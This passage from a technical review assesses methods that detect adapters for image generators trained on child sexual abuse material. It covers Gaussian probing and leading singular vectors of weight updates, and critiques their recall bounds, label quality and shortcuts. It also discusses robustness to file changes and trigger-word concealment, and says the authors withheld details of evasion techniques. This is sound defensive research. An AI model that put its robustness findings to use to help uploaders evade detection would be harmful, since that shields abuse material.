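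A method with imperfect recall can still detect every adapter in a small sample. If the true recall for Stable Diffusion 1.5 were 81.5 percent, the probability of detecting all 18 adapters would be 0.815¹⁸, or about 2.5 percent. That is the conventional limit for a two-sided 95 percent interval, so the trial is compatible with any recall from about 81 to 100 percent. When a method detects all n adapters, the exact lower bound is

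lower bound = 0.025^(1/n)

which gives 81.5 percent for 18 adapters, 89.7 percent for 34 and 95.1 percent for 74. In the worst of these cases, the method would miss nearly one CSAM adapter in five for Stable Diffusion 1.5. For FLUX.1, it would miss about one in twenty.

Combining all 126 adapters would raise the bound to about 97 percent, but that bound would apply only to the average over this particular mix of base models. The trial used a separate classifier for each base model, and a good result for FLUX.1 is weak evidence about the classifier for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

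All these bounds assume the adapters are independent, but people often publish several versions of one adapter, and one person may train many adapters on overlapping images. If the 18 adapters were six groups of three near-identical versions, there would be only six independent cases, and the lower bound would fall to about 54 percent. Near-identical versions would also make the test easier, unless each maker's adapters were kept in the same fold. Suriyakumar and colleagues do not state how many people made the adapters or whether any shared training images.

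### Harmless and adult adapters flagged as CSAM

The classifier wrongly flagged few adapters as CSAM, but the reported rates are inconsistent. In the text, Suriyakumar and colleagues write that the rates were highest for FLUX.1, at 4.21 percent of harmless adapters and 1.90 percent of adult adapters. The caption of their error chart gives a rate below 1 percent for harmless adapters on the other two base models, which is compatible with the text. But it gives 2 to 4 percent for adult adapters, which is above the 1.90 percent that the text reports as the highest rate.

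The caption and the text can both be right only if the classifier flagged up to 4 percent of adult adapters on one of the older base models, in which case FLUX.1 did not have the highest rate for adult adapters. Alternatively, the two FLUX.1 figures may be swapped in either the caption or the text. This matters because the paper treats flagged harmless adapters as real errors and flagged adult ones as possible discoveries.

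Based on the text's figures, if the FLUX.1 comparison had 500 adapters in each of the CivitAI classes, the classifier would have flagged the 74 CSAM adapters, but also about 21 harmless and 10 adult ones by mistake. About 70 percent of the flags a reviewer received would be correct. The share would be much lower on a site where CSAM adapters are rare.

Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest that some of the flagged adult adapters may have been trained partly on CSAM. This is possible because the keyword search and the gallery check were designed to find adult content and could not reliably exclude adapters trained on CSAM. The researchers recommend inspecting the flagged adapters further but do not report any results from doing so.

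If the adult class did contain unrecognised CSAM adapters, the trial's perfect recall would also be in doubt. The classifier might have flagged some of them and missed others, and the trial would have counted the missed ones as correct verdicts on adult adapters. Until someone examines the adapters, 1.90 percent is the rate at which the classifier disagreed with the labels, and the real error rate could be lower or higher.

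It would also help to know what the flagged harmless adapters depict. The most important harmless cases are adapters specialized in lawful pictures of children, such as family photographs or illustrations for children's books. A classifier that flagged every adapter specialized in children would have perfect recall in this trial, and few false flags if such adapters were rare in the harmless class. Suriyakumar and colleagues do not report results for such adapters. Testing the classifier on a set of adapters trained on lawful images of children would show whether it detects abuse material or only the presence of children.

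### Different sources for the three classes

The CSAM adapters came from authorized entities and the others from CivitAI, so the classes differed in source as well as content. The people who made the CSAM adapters may have favoured particular software, ranks or modified versions of the base model. Suriyakumar and colleagues compare training recipes for the harmless and adult classes but not for the CSAM class, even though they had just shown that a classifier can separate classes by recipe instead of content.

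The two classes of adapters may also have run on different computers. The CSAM adapters stayed with authorized entities, so they presumably ran on those entities' machines. If the CivitAI adapters ran on other hardware, rounding differences in the activations could have revealed the class. Suriyakumar and colleagues checked for such effects only by comparing different sets of probes, not machines that each handled one class.

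Projected weights come directly from the file and barely depend on the processor. Their poor result is consistent with Gaussian probing having benefited from a hardware difference, but the long lists explain it equally well. To distinguish the two explanations, the authorized entities could run a few hundred ordinary CivitAI adapters on the same machines as the CSAM adapters. If the hardware difference did not help Gaussian probing, the classifier should still label these adapters as harmless or adult.

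### Four probes for FLUX.1

Suriyakumar and colleagues used 512 probes for the two U-Net models but only four for FLUX.1. They attribute the smaller number to the size of FLUX.1 and to the limits on computing that came with the security arrangements for the CSAM adapters.

An average over four probes is much noisier than one over 512. Using the same four probes for every adapter cancels much of the error, but not the part that arises because adapters respond differently to those four. The remaining error could have contributed to the higher false-flag rate for harmless FLUX.1 adapters, but so could the choice of layers or a more varied set of uploads.

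If four probes are enough, the method needs only 120 passes through the denoiser, at 30 steps per probe, compared with 15,360 for 512 probes. Suriyakumar and colleagues could measure the loss of accuracy without further access to the CSAM adapters, by repeating the analysis of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL with four of the probes they have already recorded.

### Details that the researchers withheld

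Suriyakumar and colleagues do not disclose the names or locations of the CSAM adapters, how they were obtained or how their content was verified. They explain that such details could help people find the adapters and could compromise the security of the organisations that hold them. They tested the method on adult content partly so that other researchers could examine some of the evidence more openly.

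These are good reasons for withholding names and locations, but the result is harder to interpret without an account of how the adapters were verified. An investigator might have found the training images on a suspect's computer, seen illegal images that the adapter produced, or relied on how its maker advertised it. Only finding the training images would directly establish that the adapter was specialised. If the organisations mostly held openly advertised adapters, the trial would have tested the method on the most blatant cases, and recall could be lower for adapters that combine illegal images with other material.

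An authorized organisation that took no part in the study could check the labels. It could then publish how many adapters it had confirmed by each kind of evidence and how many makers they came from, without identifying any of them. That would answer the main questions about label quality and independence at little risk.

Outside researchers will also have to assemble new image collections to repeat the controlled test. Once the paper is published, Suriyakumar and colleagues plan to delete their adult image collections and the adapters they trained on them, because people may have shared some of the images without the subjects' consent.

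Organisations may begin using Gaussian probing in partnership with Thorn. Suriyakumar and colleagues ask anyone who finds a weakness to report it privately and to publish it only after current users have received a fix. According to Zewe, the team next plans to test the method on a larger set of adapters.

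## Leading singular directions: screening without running the model

Gaussian probing must load the base model and run it many times for each adapter. The method that Africa and colleagues published in July 2026 needs only the adapter's file. For each of several weight matrices, it computes the leading left singular vector, u₁, of the update ΔW, and it gives these vectors to a simple classifier. The researchers developed the method on adapters for harmless subjects, including faces of different ages, and never trained an adapter on CSAM.

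### What u₁ measures

Han and colleagues' W2T describes each update by all its singular values and both sets of singular vectors. Africa and colleagues keep only the output direction with the largest singular value.

They justify this with a simplified adapter that has learned a single subject. In each layer, its update has the form

ΔW = γ · w aᵀ

where a is the input pattern that activates the update, w is the direction in which the layer's output then changes, and γ is the strength. For an input x, the layer adds γ(a · x)w to its normal output.

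With w = (3, 4), a = (1, 0) and γ = 2, the update is

ΔW = [[6, 0], [8, 0]]

which has 6 and 8 in its first column and zeros in its second. An input of (1, 0) adds (6, 8) to the output, an input of (0.5, 0) adds (3, 4), and an input of (0, 1) adds nothing. Every addition lies along the same line. Scaled to length 1, its direction is (0.6, 0.8), which is u₁.

Multiplying the update by 4 raises its singular value from 10 to 40 but leaves u₁ at (0.6, 0.8). Changing a to (0, 1) moves the 6 and the 8 to the second column but doesn't change u₁. The way the file splits ΔW between B and A doesn't affect u₁ either, because u₁ depends only on their product. The sign of u₁ is arbitrary because (−0.6, −0.8) describes the same line, so the program aligns the signs across adapters.

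### Why the output side should carry the subject

A cross-attention value matrix takes the prompt's word vectors as input and outputs the numbers that the layer blends into the latent. Two people who train adapters on photographs of beagles may use different captions and trigger words, so their adapters will respond to different inputs. But both adapters have to change the latent in ways that produce beagles, so their output directions are more likely to be similar than their input directions.

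Training gives a second reason. Under plain gradient descent, each step changes ΔW by the product of the layer's input and an error signal at its output. If the error signals for pictures of one subject share a component along w, that component accumulates over the steps while the rest partly cancels.

LoRA's starting values also favour the output side. B starts at zero and A at random numbers A₀, so the first training step produces an update proportional to

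w (A₀ᵀA₀a)ᵀ

The output direction w is intact, but the input pattern a has passed through a random matrix. At rank 16, with the 768-number word vectors of Stable Diffusion 1.5, the resulting pattern has a cosine similarity of only about 0.14 with a. This describes only the start of training, because later steps also adjust A.

By this argument, u₁ recovers w when one direction dominates the update. Only experiments can show whether adapters trained by different people for the same subject have the same w.

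Studies of other kinds of model make that more plausible. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) fine-tuned the image-and-text network CLIP on three sets of pictures and examined the singular vectors of the weight changes. Most matched the new subject. For a set of flower pictures, the leading ones corresponded to phrases such as "alpine flowers". *Watch the Weights* (2025) makes the same assumption about language models and monitors them by comparing their activations with the leading singular vectors of their weight changes.

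Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, identified hidden traits without labelled adapters. They trained adapters for a vision-language model on number sequences generated by a copy of the model instructed to love, say, cats. They could name nearly every adapter's trait by converting its weight changes into words from the model's vocabulary. A denoiser's layers have no such vocabulary for translating u₁, so a classifier has to learn from labelled adapters which directions go with which subjects.

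The right singular vectors can also be useful, because in cross-attention they can be compared directly with prompts. *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* describes a search for prompts whose word vectors align with an adapter's leading right singular vectors. The search produces no images, but the examiner then generates images from the shortlisted prompts to identify the concept, so the full method cannot be used for CSAM.

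### How much an imperfect update can turn the direction

A real update is never exactly γ · w aᵀ. It also contains traces of backgrounds, individual pictures and random variation in training. Africa and colleagues use a standard result from matrix theory, Wedin's theorem, to limit how far these can turn u₁. Suppose an update has largest singular value σ₁ and second largest σ₂, and adding a disturbance E changes its leading direction from u₁ to ũ₁. If g = σ₁ − σ₂ is the gap and ε is the most that E can stretch an input of length 1, then

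sin(angle between u₁ and ũ₁) ≤ ε / (g − ε), provided that ε is less than g

The leading direction is stable when the update's largest singular value, σ₁, exceeds the second largest, σ₂, by much more than the size of the disturbance. The example update has σ₁ = 10 and σ₂ = 0. A disturbance of size 1 can turn its leading direction by an angle whose sine is at most 1/(10 − 1) = 1/9, or about 6 degrees. If σ₂ were 8, the limit on the sine would be 1/(2 − 1) = 1, which allows any angle up to 90 degrees.

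The guarantee therefore depends on the gap in real adapters. Africa and colleagues show how to check for a dominant direction by comparing the size of the whole update with its largest singular value, but don't report this measurement for their own adapters. The theory explains why u₁ could be stable, and their tests provide the evidence that it is.

### Seven kinds of subject

The main test used 957 adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5, each trained on one concept, such as a bird species or a kind of scene. Africa and colleagues randomly varied the rank (8, 16 or 32), the learning rate, the optimizer and the style of the captions. For each adapter, they extracted u₁ from each of the 16 cross-attention value matrices and joined these vectors into a list of 12,480 numbers.

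A logistic regression, which is a linear classifier that outputs probabilities, had to identify the category. Africa and colleagues calculated an AUROC for each category against the other six and averaged the seven scores:

| Category | Image source | Adapters | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, grouped by apparent age | AI-Face | 300 | 0.998 |
| Animal genera | iNaturalist | 300 | 0.984 |
| Birds | CUB | 100 | 0.945 |
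| Scenes | SUN397 | 100 | 0.963 |
| Objects | Caltech-101 | 100 | 0.989 |
| Textures | DTD | 47 | 0.951 |
| Land cover | EuroSAT | 10 | 1.000 |
| Average | | 957 | 0.976 |

The average gives the ten land-cover adapters as much weight as the 300 face adapters. It also makes the classifier look more reliable than it is. When the classifier assigned each adapter a single category, its recall averaged over the categories was 76 percent, far above the 14 percent expected from guessing. A platform that tagged uploads this way would still make many mistakes.

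The method needed few labelled adapters. Its AUROC was about 0.87 with three adapters per category and levelled off near 0.97 with 80. W2T was still improving at about 8,000 adapters, though its task, predicting attributes of individual faces, was harder. A method that works with dozens of examples is much more practical when only authorized organisations hold adapters for the target category.

### Direction, magnitude and training recipe

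Africa and colleagues compared u₁ with other features of the same 16 updates, again on all seven categories:

| Feature | Numbers per adapter | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Three leading left singular vectors | 37,440 | 0.985 |
| Leading left singular vector, u₁ | 12,480 | 0.979 |
| Eight largest singular values | 128 | 0.959 |
| ΔW averaged over its inputs | 12,480 | 0.872 |
| Overall size of each update | 16 | 0.850 |
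| Leading right singular vector, v₁ | 12,288 | 0.822 |

The large difference between u₁ and v₁ supports using the output side. Adding v₁ to u₁ didn't help, and adding the second and third left vectors reduced the share of misranked pairs only from 2.1 to 1.5 percent.

Africa and colleagues also conclude that the direction of the update identifies the subject and its magnitude does not. The table doesn't support the claim about magnitude, because the eight singular values, which contain no directions, reached 0.959 with about a hundredth as many numbers as u₁. The singular values may reflect how varied the training pictures were, since Putterman and colleagues found that they were the best predictor of how many classes an adapter had learned. Pictures of one texture probably vary less than pictures of a hundred different faces. Comparing only the face adapters would show whether singular values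 still predict the label when the training sets are equally varied, but Africa and colleagues ran this comparison only on the seven categories.

u₁ seems to contain little information about an adapter's training recipe. When Africa and colleagues trained classifiers to predict the rank, learning rate and optimizer from u₁, the AUROCs were 0.51, 0.55 and 0.43, roughly what guessing would give. They had assigned the recipes at random, so the recipe couldn't have revealed the subject in their own test. These results are more relevant to public sites, where Suriyakumar and colleagues found that recipes differ with the content. If u₁ barely responds to the recipe, a classifier trained on u₁ can't use the recipe as a shortcut to the content there.

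However, the control covers a limited range of training recipes. Every adapter trained for 100 passes over its images, and the highest learning rate was only four times the lowest. Suriyakumar and colleagues' controlled test covered a much wider range, including single-step runs, whose updates may not yet have a clear leading direction.

Captions may explain much of Duszenko and Bielak's best result, which came from the same kind of matrix. Africa and colleagues checked for an effect of captions by training more adapters with random ones. The direction u₁ still identified the subject, with an AUROC of 1.00, against 0.99 with real captions. So the pictures alone can determine u₁, at least for the animal genera and age groups in this control.

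### Birds from two collections

Each category in the seven-way test came from its own image collection, so a classifier could score well by recognising the collection instead of the subject. The problem is worse for the animal genera category, which included 100 adapters for a genus of woodpeckers that the classifier had to distinguish from the bird category. Both depict birds, so the classifier needed a difference in species or in the pictures themselves, such as how iNaturalist's contributors frame their photographs.

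Africa and colleagues used the woodpeckers to test how much the collection matters. They trained a classifier to separate birds from everything else, using bird adapters from only one collection, and tested it on bird adapters from the other:

| Bird adapters used for training | Bird adapters used for testing | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Both collections | Both collections | 0.957 |
| CUB | iNaturalist | 0.77 |
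| iNaturalist | CUB | 0.85 |

They conclude that u₁ encodes the subject and "not merely dataset provenance". The scores show that some of the signal carries over to a new collection, but the share of misranked pairs rose from about 4 percent to between 15 and 23 percent, so part of the signal may well come from the dataset.

The drop could have other causes. A classifier trained on only one genus of woodpecker has little information about what birds in general have in common. In the other direction, the harmless training examples included butterflies from iNaturalist, so the classifier could learn to treat signs of iNaturalist as evidence against a bird, which would lower its scores for the woodpeckers. Adding harmless adapters from both collections and several bird families from each would help separate these effects. Until then, 0.77 to 0.85 is a better guide than 0.976 to how u₁ might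 perform on adapters trained on unfamiliar pictures.

In a small study of language models, *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes*, Rane (2026) trained 36 adapters on 18 datasets in five domains, such as medicine and computer code. Using statistics of the weight updates, a classifier identified every adapter's training dataset correctly. When it had to name the domain of an adapter trained on an unfamiliar dataset, it was right only 42 percent of the time. Guessing would be right 20 percent of the time, which was within the result's range of uncertainty. Rane's statistics were norms and singular values, which leave out the singular directions, so u₁ might generalize better. Still, the result suggests that a classifier can recognize familiar datasets without being able to recognize their subjects in new ones.

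### Apparent age as a lawful proxy

An adapter specialized in CSAM has learned about both children and sexual content. Africa and colleagues studied the part about children through a harmless proxy, the apparent age of a face. They propose that a safety team could train a detector on lawful adapters of this kind and use it to screen uploads, without training on the illegal combination.

Another test used 300 adapters trained on synthetic faces of children, youths or adults. All the faces came from AI-Face, so differences between image collections couldn't reveal the age group. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, separated the three groups with an average AUROC of 0.993. This is stronger evidence than the seven-way test because the groups differ much less. The classifier could still have used a shortcut, because AI-Face may combine images from several generators,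 and one of them could have supplied more of the child faces.

Africa and colleagues repeated the tests on two other base models, SDXL and FLUX.1-schnell, training a separate classifier for each. On SDXL they used 70 cross-attention matrices. FLUX.1 has no separate cross-attention, so they used the 19 blocks in which image and text tokens have their own weights. Suriyakumar and colleagues had used a different version, FLUX.1-dev.

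| Base model | Seven categories | Age groups | Animal genera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.976 | 0.993 | 0.987 |
| SDXL | 0.997 | 0.987 | 0.940 |
| FLUX.1-schnell | 1.000 | 0.978 | 0.998 |

The age scores are similar on all three, which is encouraging because FLUX and SDXL models account for most of the public adapters in the metadata survey. The perfect seven-way score on FLUX.1 is less informative because each category still came from its own collection. Larger models may capture a collection's style, as well as its subject, more clearly.

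### Adapters that have nothing to do with age

Most uploads to a sharing site don't concern anyone's age. A detector that can only classify adapters as child, youth or adult should give all three classes about the same probability for a landscape adapter, so that a platform can ignore it. Africa and colleagues call this abstention.

They applied the age detector to 627 adapters for birds, scenes, objects, textures and land cover. The highest of the three probabilities averaged 0.367, barely above the 0.333 of an even split, and it never exceeded their threshold of 0.7. The SDXL version also gave no confident answers on 627 such adapters. If those adapters are representative, the false positive rate could be as high as about 0.6 percent even with no errors in 627. On a site with 200,000 new adapters a month, that could mean 1,200 false flags a month.

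Africa and colleagues also tested the detector on 100 adapters trained on people. Again no probability exceeded 0.7, and the highest averaged 0.40. Because these adapters had no age labels, the researchers take this as a sign that the detector responds to age and not to faces in general.

The missing labels don't explain the result, because the people in the pictures had apparent ages whether or not anyone recorded them. A working age detector should have classified most adapters trained on adults as adult. A harmless explanation is that each adapter's training pictures mixed people of different ages. A more worrying one is that the detector works only on adapters trained on AI-Face, and so might also abstain on an adapter trained on real photographs of children. Abstentions would then suggest missed targets as well as few false alarms. Testing the detector on lawful adapters for child and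 adult faces from a second collection would settle this.

A platform would still need labels, because looking for unusual adapters is not reliable for every category. Africa and colleagues tested two standard novelty detection methods, which learn from some categories and flag anything that looks different. The methods detected textures (AUROC 0.96) and scenes (0.92) well, but did no better than guessing on faces grouped by age (0.49).

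### Mixtures of adult and child faces

Uploaders don't always train on a single age group. Africa and colleagues trained 270 more adapters on mixtures of adult and child faces, with 10 to 90 percent child faces. They scored these adapters with the detector trained only on the three separate age groups.

The probability the detector assigned to "child" rose steadily with the share of child faces, with a Spearman correlation of 0.94 (1 means the two orderings match exactly). The detector therefore responds to intermediate cases as well as the extremes it learned from.

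The probability passed the midpoint when about 55 percent of the faces were children's. A platform that used the midpoint as its threshold would miss most adapters trained on a minority of child faces, so it would need to lower the threshold and accept more false flags. The experiment shows that the detector's score follows the proportion of child faces, but because it varied only age, it doesn't show how sexual content in the pictures would change the score.

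### Changes to the file

Africa and colleagues tested whether altering an adapter's weights would stop the detector from recognising its age group. The detector was trained on unaltered adapters, on which its AUROC was 0.992.

| Change to the adapter | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.992 |
| Rescaling by 0.25 or 4 | 0.992 |
| Equalizing the sizes of the updates | 0.992 |
| Rounding to 16 or 8 bits | 0.992 |
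| Rounding to 4 bits | 0.990 |
| Random noise as large as the weights | 0.985 |
| Random noise twice as large as the weights | 0.971 |

The results for rescaling and equalizing follow from the definition of u₁, as in the 2 by 2 example. Suriyakumar and colleagues' projected weights lost accuracy when the sizes were equalized. u₁ avoids this loss because it doesn't include size.

The perturbation bound helps to explain the more surprising noise result. Random noise spreads over all the directions in a matrix, while the learned subject is concentrated in a few. In a 1,280 by 768 matrix, random noise with the same total size as a rank-1 update can stretch an input only about 6 percent as much as the update can. The bound implies that this noise could turn u₁ by at most about 4 degrees. This calculation assumes that a single direction dominates and that the noise is added to ΔW, which Africa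 and colleagues don't specify.

These tests cover accidental changes and crude attempts at evasion. Africa and colleagues report that two other techniques were moderately effective against the method, but they withhold the details to avoid helping evaders. The table therefore does not measure how well u₁ would work against a determined uploader.

### Subjects tied to a trigger word

An adapter's weights must encode its subject whether or not anyone knows the trigger word, so a weight-space method might detect a subject that output-based tests miss.

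Africa and colleagues trained 60 adapters whose age group was tied to a trigger word and 60 that had learned it openly. For the open adapters, u₁ separated the three age groups perfectly. For the trigger-word adapters, the average AUROC was 0.83, with 0.96 for children and 0.68 for youths, which implies about 0.85 for adults.

The paper compares these scores with a chance level of 0.33, which is the expected accuracy of guessing among three equally common groups. But the scores are AUROCs, and guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 regardless of the number of groups. The youth score is therefore only 0.18 above chance. If the 60 adapters were divided equally among the groups, the youth score's 95 percent interval would run from about 0.53 to 0.83, so u₁ may contain little information about that group. The child score is well above chance even with so few adapters.

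Africa and colleagues appear to have trained and tested the classifier within the group of 60, so it would have learned from other adapters with triggers and known age groups. A platform would more likely have a detector trained on open adapters, and that detector could be less accurate on hidden subjects. Africa and colleagues also trained 240 adapters that tie an animal species to a trigger, but they report no scores for these.

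u₁ also distinguished all the adapters with triggers from the open ones. This doesn't give a platform a general test for hidden content. The two groups had different training images, because the adapters with triggers also learned from ordinary pictures, and harmless adapters can have both features.

### Comparison with earlier methods

Africa and colleagues ran Gaussian probing on their own adapters, with 1,024 probes and 30 denoising steps:

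| Test | u₁ | Gaussian probing |
|---|---|---|
| Seven categories | 0.976 | 0.986 |
| Age groups | 0.993 | 0.967 |
| Animal genera | 0.987 | 0.860 |

Gaussian probing did slightly better than u₁ on the seven-category test and worse on tests within a single kind of subject. Among the seven categories, it was stronger on birds, scenes and textures, while u₁ was stronger on faces, genera, objects and land cover.

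The comparison is somewhat unfair to Gaussian probing, which used only activations from the middle block, because Suriyakumar and colleagues got better results by combining layers. u₁ used matrices from the whole network, and its seven-way score fell from 0.976 to 0.783 when Africa and colleagues restricted it to the one matrix in the middle block. Gaussian probing loses less from this restriction because activations in the middle block also reflect changes to all the layers before it, but using more layers might have raised its score of 0.860 for genera.

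Combining the two methods worked better than using either alone. On 860 adapters for which Africa and colleagues had both sets of features, average recall was 74 percent for u₁ and 82 percent for Gaussian probing. Joining the features, averaging the two classifiers' probabilities, or using the more confident classifier raised average recall to 88 to 90 percent and AUROC to between 0.993 and 0.995. The two methods evidently make different mistakes, although the same differences between image collections could still be helping both.

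The methods differ far more in computing time than in accuracy. At the speed of Han and colleagues' decomposition, processing 16 matrices from each of 200,000 adapters would take about 42 minutes, excluding file loading, whereas Gaussian probing with 1,024 probes would occupy more than a hundred graphics processors for a month. A platform could therefore calculate u₁ for every upload and reserve activation-space screening for adapters on which the first classifier gives low-confidence results.

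u₁ also beat the two older weight-space methods, summary statistics and principal components, on both AUROC and average recall. Africa and colleagues first adapted the principal components to work with mixed ranks, because Liu and colleagues had designed their method for adapters trained with one recipe at rank 16. Without that change, and using only the rank-16 adapters, it scored 0.673. The lower score doesn't contradict Liu and colleagues' good results with painters, since learning rates varied in the new set and it had far fewer adapters in total from which to compute the components.

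Some uploads don't alter the cross-attention matrices that u₁ normally comes from. Among the public adapters whose layers Africa and colleagues could identify, 20.5 percent changed only feedforward and projection layers. In a small test with 120 adapters and four categories, u₁ from those layers had an AUROC of 0.998, the same as u₁ from cross-attention. A platform would need a separate classifier for such adapters. Africa and colleagues haven't tested the method on the text encoder, so it's unknown whether u₁ could identify the subject of an adapter that changes only that component.

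## How far the labelled tests can be trusted

The scores for these methods measure how often a verdict matches a label. They predict performance on a sharing site only if the labels are right and the test adapters resemble the ones people upload.

### Where the labels came from

Researchers who train their own adapters know every image that went into them, so their labels are the most reliable, but even these labels are simplified. Han and colleagues gave a celebrity's adapter an attribute if most of the person's 21 photographs had it. If a man wears glasses in ten of the 21, his adapter is labelled "no glasses", and a network that detects the glasses is marked wrong. Such labels also describe the training images, not how much the adapter learned from them. In the controlled test by Suriyakumar and colleagues, an adapter trained for one step had the same label as one trained for a thousand.

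Labels from a sharing site depend on how uploaders present their work. Yuan and colleagues and Suriyakumar and colleagues both used selected samples, which probably contain fewer ambiguous uploads than a platform receives. A wrong tag gives PAIA the wrong reference pictures for only one adapter, but a classifier trained on wrong labels may repeat the mistake on other adapters.

Only authorized organisations can hold CSAM adapters, and they have not published the evidence behind their labels. Africa and colleagues avoid this problem by using age as a proxy category. They know exactly which age group each of their face adapters learned, but age is not what a platform wants to find.

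The table compares the main tests. "Own training" means that the researchers made the adapters themselves.

| Test | Labels from | Base models | Adapters | Recipe variation | Split | Target category tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duszenko and Bielak, main set | Own training | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Nominally 1,000, 10,000 and 50,000 | None | Random | No: ten everyday classes |
| Duszenko and Bielak, adult set | Own training | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 160 | None | Random | Yes: adult content |
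| Han and colleagues | Own training | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 10,177 faces; 11,788 birds | Learning rate and steps | Random | No: visible attributes |
| Grävinghoff and colleagues | Attribute labels released with the adapters | Realistic Vision 5.1 | 8,192 | Rank 1 in the main tests | Random | No: facial attributes |
| Yuan and colleagues, controlled | Own training | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 320 reported | None | New pictures of the same concepts | Yes: chosen people and characters |
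| Yuan and colleagues, CivitAI | Platform tags, manual sorting | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 690 | Uploaders' own | Ten matching and ten unrelated pictures per adapter | Yes: chosen concepts |
| Suriyakumar and colleagues, controlled | Own training | Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL, FLUX.1-dev | 1,000 per class | Wide, at random | Random; whole datasets withheld | Yes: adult content |
| Suriyakumar and colleagues, CivitAI | Keywords, galleries, user reports | SDXL | 1,118 reported | Uploaders' own | Random | Yes: adult content |
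| Suriyakumar and colleagues, CSAM trial | Authorized holders; CivitAI for the other classes | Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL, FLUX.1-dev | 126 CSAM; about 1,000 others | Makers' own | Five folds | Yes: CSAM |
| Africa and colleagues | Own training | Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL, FLUX.1-schnell | 957; 948; 807 | Moderate, at random | Random; one bird source withheld | No: apparent age as a proxy |

The tests with the most certain labels use the most artificial adapters. Only one test includes CSAM, and it has few target adapters and the least public information about them.

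### Recipe shortcuts

On public sites, a classifier can predict a file's label from differences in training recipe. The size of the updates alone predicted adult content there about as well as projected weights did. The number of arrays in a file can also differ with the label. In the CivitAI collection of Suriyakumar and colleagues, the middle half of the harmless files contained 792 arrays of numbers each, while at least a quarter of the adult files contained 834 or more, presumably because the larger files alter extra parts of the model. A classifier could use that difference to separate the two groups without detecting anything about the pictures.

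Training every adapter with the same recipe removes this shortcut. Choosing each adapter's recipe at random also removes it, and tests the method across the range of recipes the researchers choose. The highest learning rate was 4 times the lowest for Africa and colleagues, 30 times for Han and colleagues and 100 times for Suriyakumar and colleagues.

Researchers can't randomize the recipes of adapters that other people made, but they could pair each adult adapter with a harmless one of the same rank, base model and training software, and test the classifier only on such pairs. They could also train a second classifier on the recipe alone and publish both scores. If rank, number of steps and number of arrays gave an AUROC of 0.85, a screening score of 0.92 would be much less impressive. Suriyakumar and colleagues made this comparison for magnitudes but not for the full set of recorded settings.

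Shuffling the labels is a common check, but it can't show whether a classifier relies on a shortcut. Africa and colleagues randomly reassigned the labels among the adapters and repeated their seven-category test, and the AUROC fell to 0.50. That rules out some programming errors, such as a classifier that sees the test labels. But if the classifier had relied on a link between adapter rank and category, shuffling would have broken that link too, and the AUROC would still have fallen to 0.50.

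### Datasets, people and makers that appear on both sides

A leave-dataset-out test is the best way to check whether a classifier is only recognising which dataset an adapter was trained on, but its strength depends on the number of datasets, not the number of adapters. Suriyakumar and colleagues trained 1,000 adult adapters from three image collections, so the sample size for judging how well a classifier handles a new collection is closer to three than to 1,000.

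Published error margins often leave this out. Africa and colleagues give their seven-category AUROC as 0.976 with a 95 percent interval of plus or minus 0.001. They computed the interval by splitting the same adapters into folds eight different ways, so it measures only how much the score depends on the split. For land cover, the same procedure gives 1.000 plus or minus 0.000 from ten adapters. When they changed the source of the bird pictures, the AUROC for birds fell by more than 0.1, over a hundred times the stated margin.

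Near-duplicates cause the same problem on a smaller scale. Grävinghoff and colleagues had several adapters for most of the people in their collection and split them without regard to the person, so adapters for one person could fall in both the training and test sets. Han and colleagues' bird test has a similar weakness. They trained each adapter on a single photograph, but the 11,788 photographs show only 200 species, or about 59 per species. With 80 percent of the adapters used for training, a typical test adapter had about 47 others of its species in the training set. Birds of one species share most of their plumage, so the network could predict many attributes by recognizing the species. Han and colleagues' face test doesn't have this problem because each person has only one adapter.

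The solution is to keep related adapters in the same fold, grouping face adapters by person and public adapters by uploader. The organisations that hold CSAM adapters could give each known maker a code, keep each maker's adapters in the same fold, and publish only the resulting score, so that nobody outside would learn who the makers were.

PAIA avoids leaks between adapters by fitting a new outlier detector to each one, so no detector can learn from one adapter and later recognize its near-copy. Duplicates would still make the results seem more certain than they are, because ten copies of one adapter would count as ten successes or ten failures. Yuan and colleagues reduced this effect by removing adapters with duplicate concepts by hand.

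### Label noise

Showing that a method has a very low false positive rate requires a test set with an even lower rate of labelling errors. Suppose the goal is to show a rate below 0.1 percent, using 3,700 adapters labelled "harmless". If four of them are actually adult adapters and the method flags only those four, its measured false positive rate will be 0.11 percent even though it made no mistakes. Uploaders' tags are probably wrong more often than that.

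Where the content is lawful, a person can check the adapters on which the method and the label disagree. Checking only these will usually raise the method's score. Inspection may show that the method was right to flag an adapter labelled "harmless", but nobody inspects the adapters that the method and the label both got wrong. A fair check therefore also needs a random sample of adapters on which the two agree, and the person checking should not know the label or the method's result.

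### Changes in base models and training tools

In machine learning, dataset shift is a difference between the data used to build or test a method and the data it is later used on. Among image generators, the most obvious shift is in the base models. Stable Diffusion 1.5 was the dominant base model on CivitAI when Yuan and colleagues collected their adapters, but it accounted for 4 percent of adapters in the later survey by Africa and colleagues. The two surveys may have covered different sites, so the size of the change is uncertain. Still, six of the ten tests in the table used only Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 or a model derived from 1.5. None of the tests covers three newer generators, Qwen-Image, Z-Image and the video generator Wan, which together made up 4.6 percent of the later survey's sample.

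Modified base models also make the test results harder to interpret. Africa and colleagues counted adapters for Pony and Illustrious, two popular modified versions of SDXL, as SDXL adapters. A detector for ordinary SDXL might do worse on these adapters. If people who make adult content prefer certain modified versions, a classifier could also learn to recognize the version instead of the content. Suriyakumar and colleagues list the choice of starting model among the complications that their controlled test removed.

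Training software can change faster than base models. Two programs produced about two-thirds of the adapters in the survey. If one of them changed its default rank or the layers it alters by default, a large share of new uploads would change within weeks, even if the uploaders' pictures stayed the same.

The natural test for this is to train a classifier on adapters uploaded before a certain date and test it on later ones. None of the tests in the table did so, although the upload dates on a public site would make it easy. Random folds mix old and new adapters, so the classifier trains on adapters made with tools that did not exist when a platform would have had to train it. A screening team could also train a few dozen lawful adapters with each new release of the popular programs and check whether the detector still classifies them correctly.

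### Testing the parts instead of the whole

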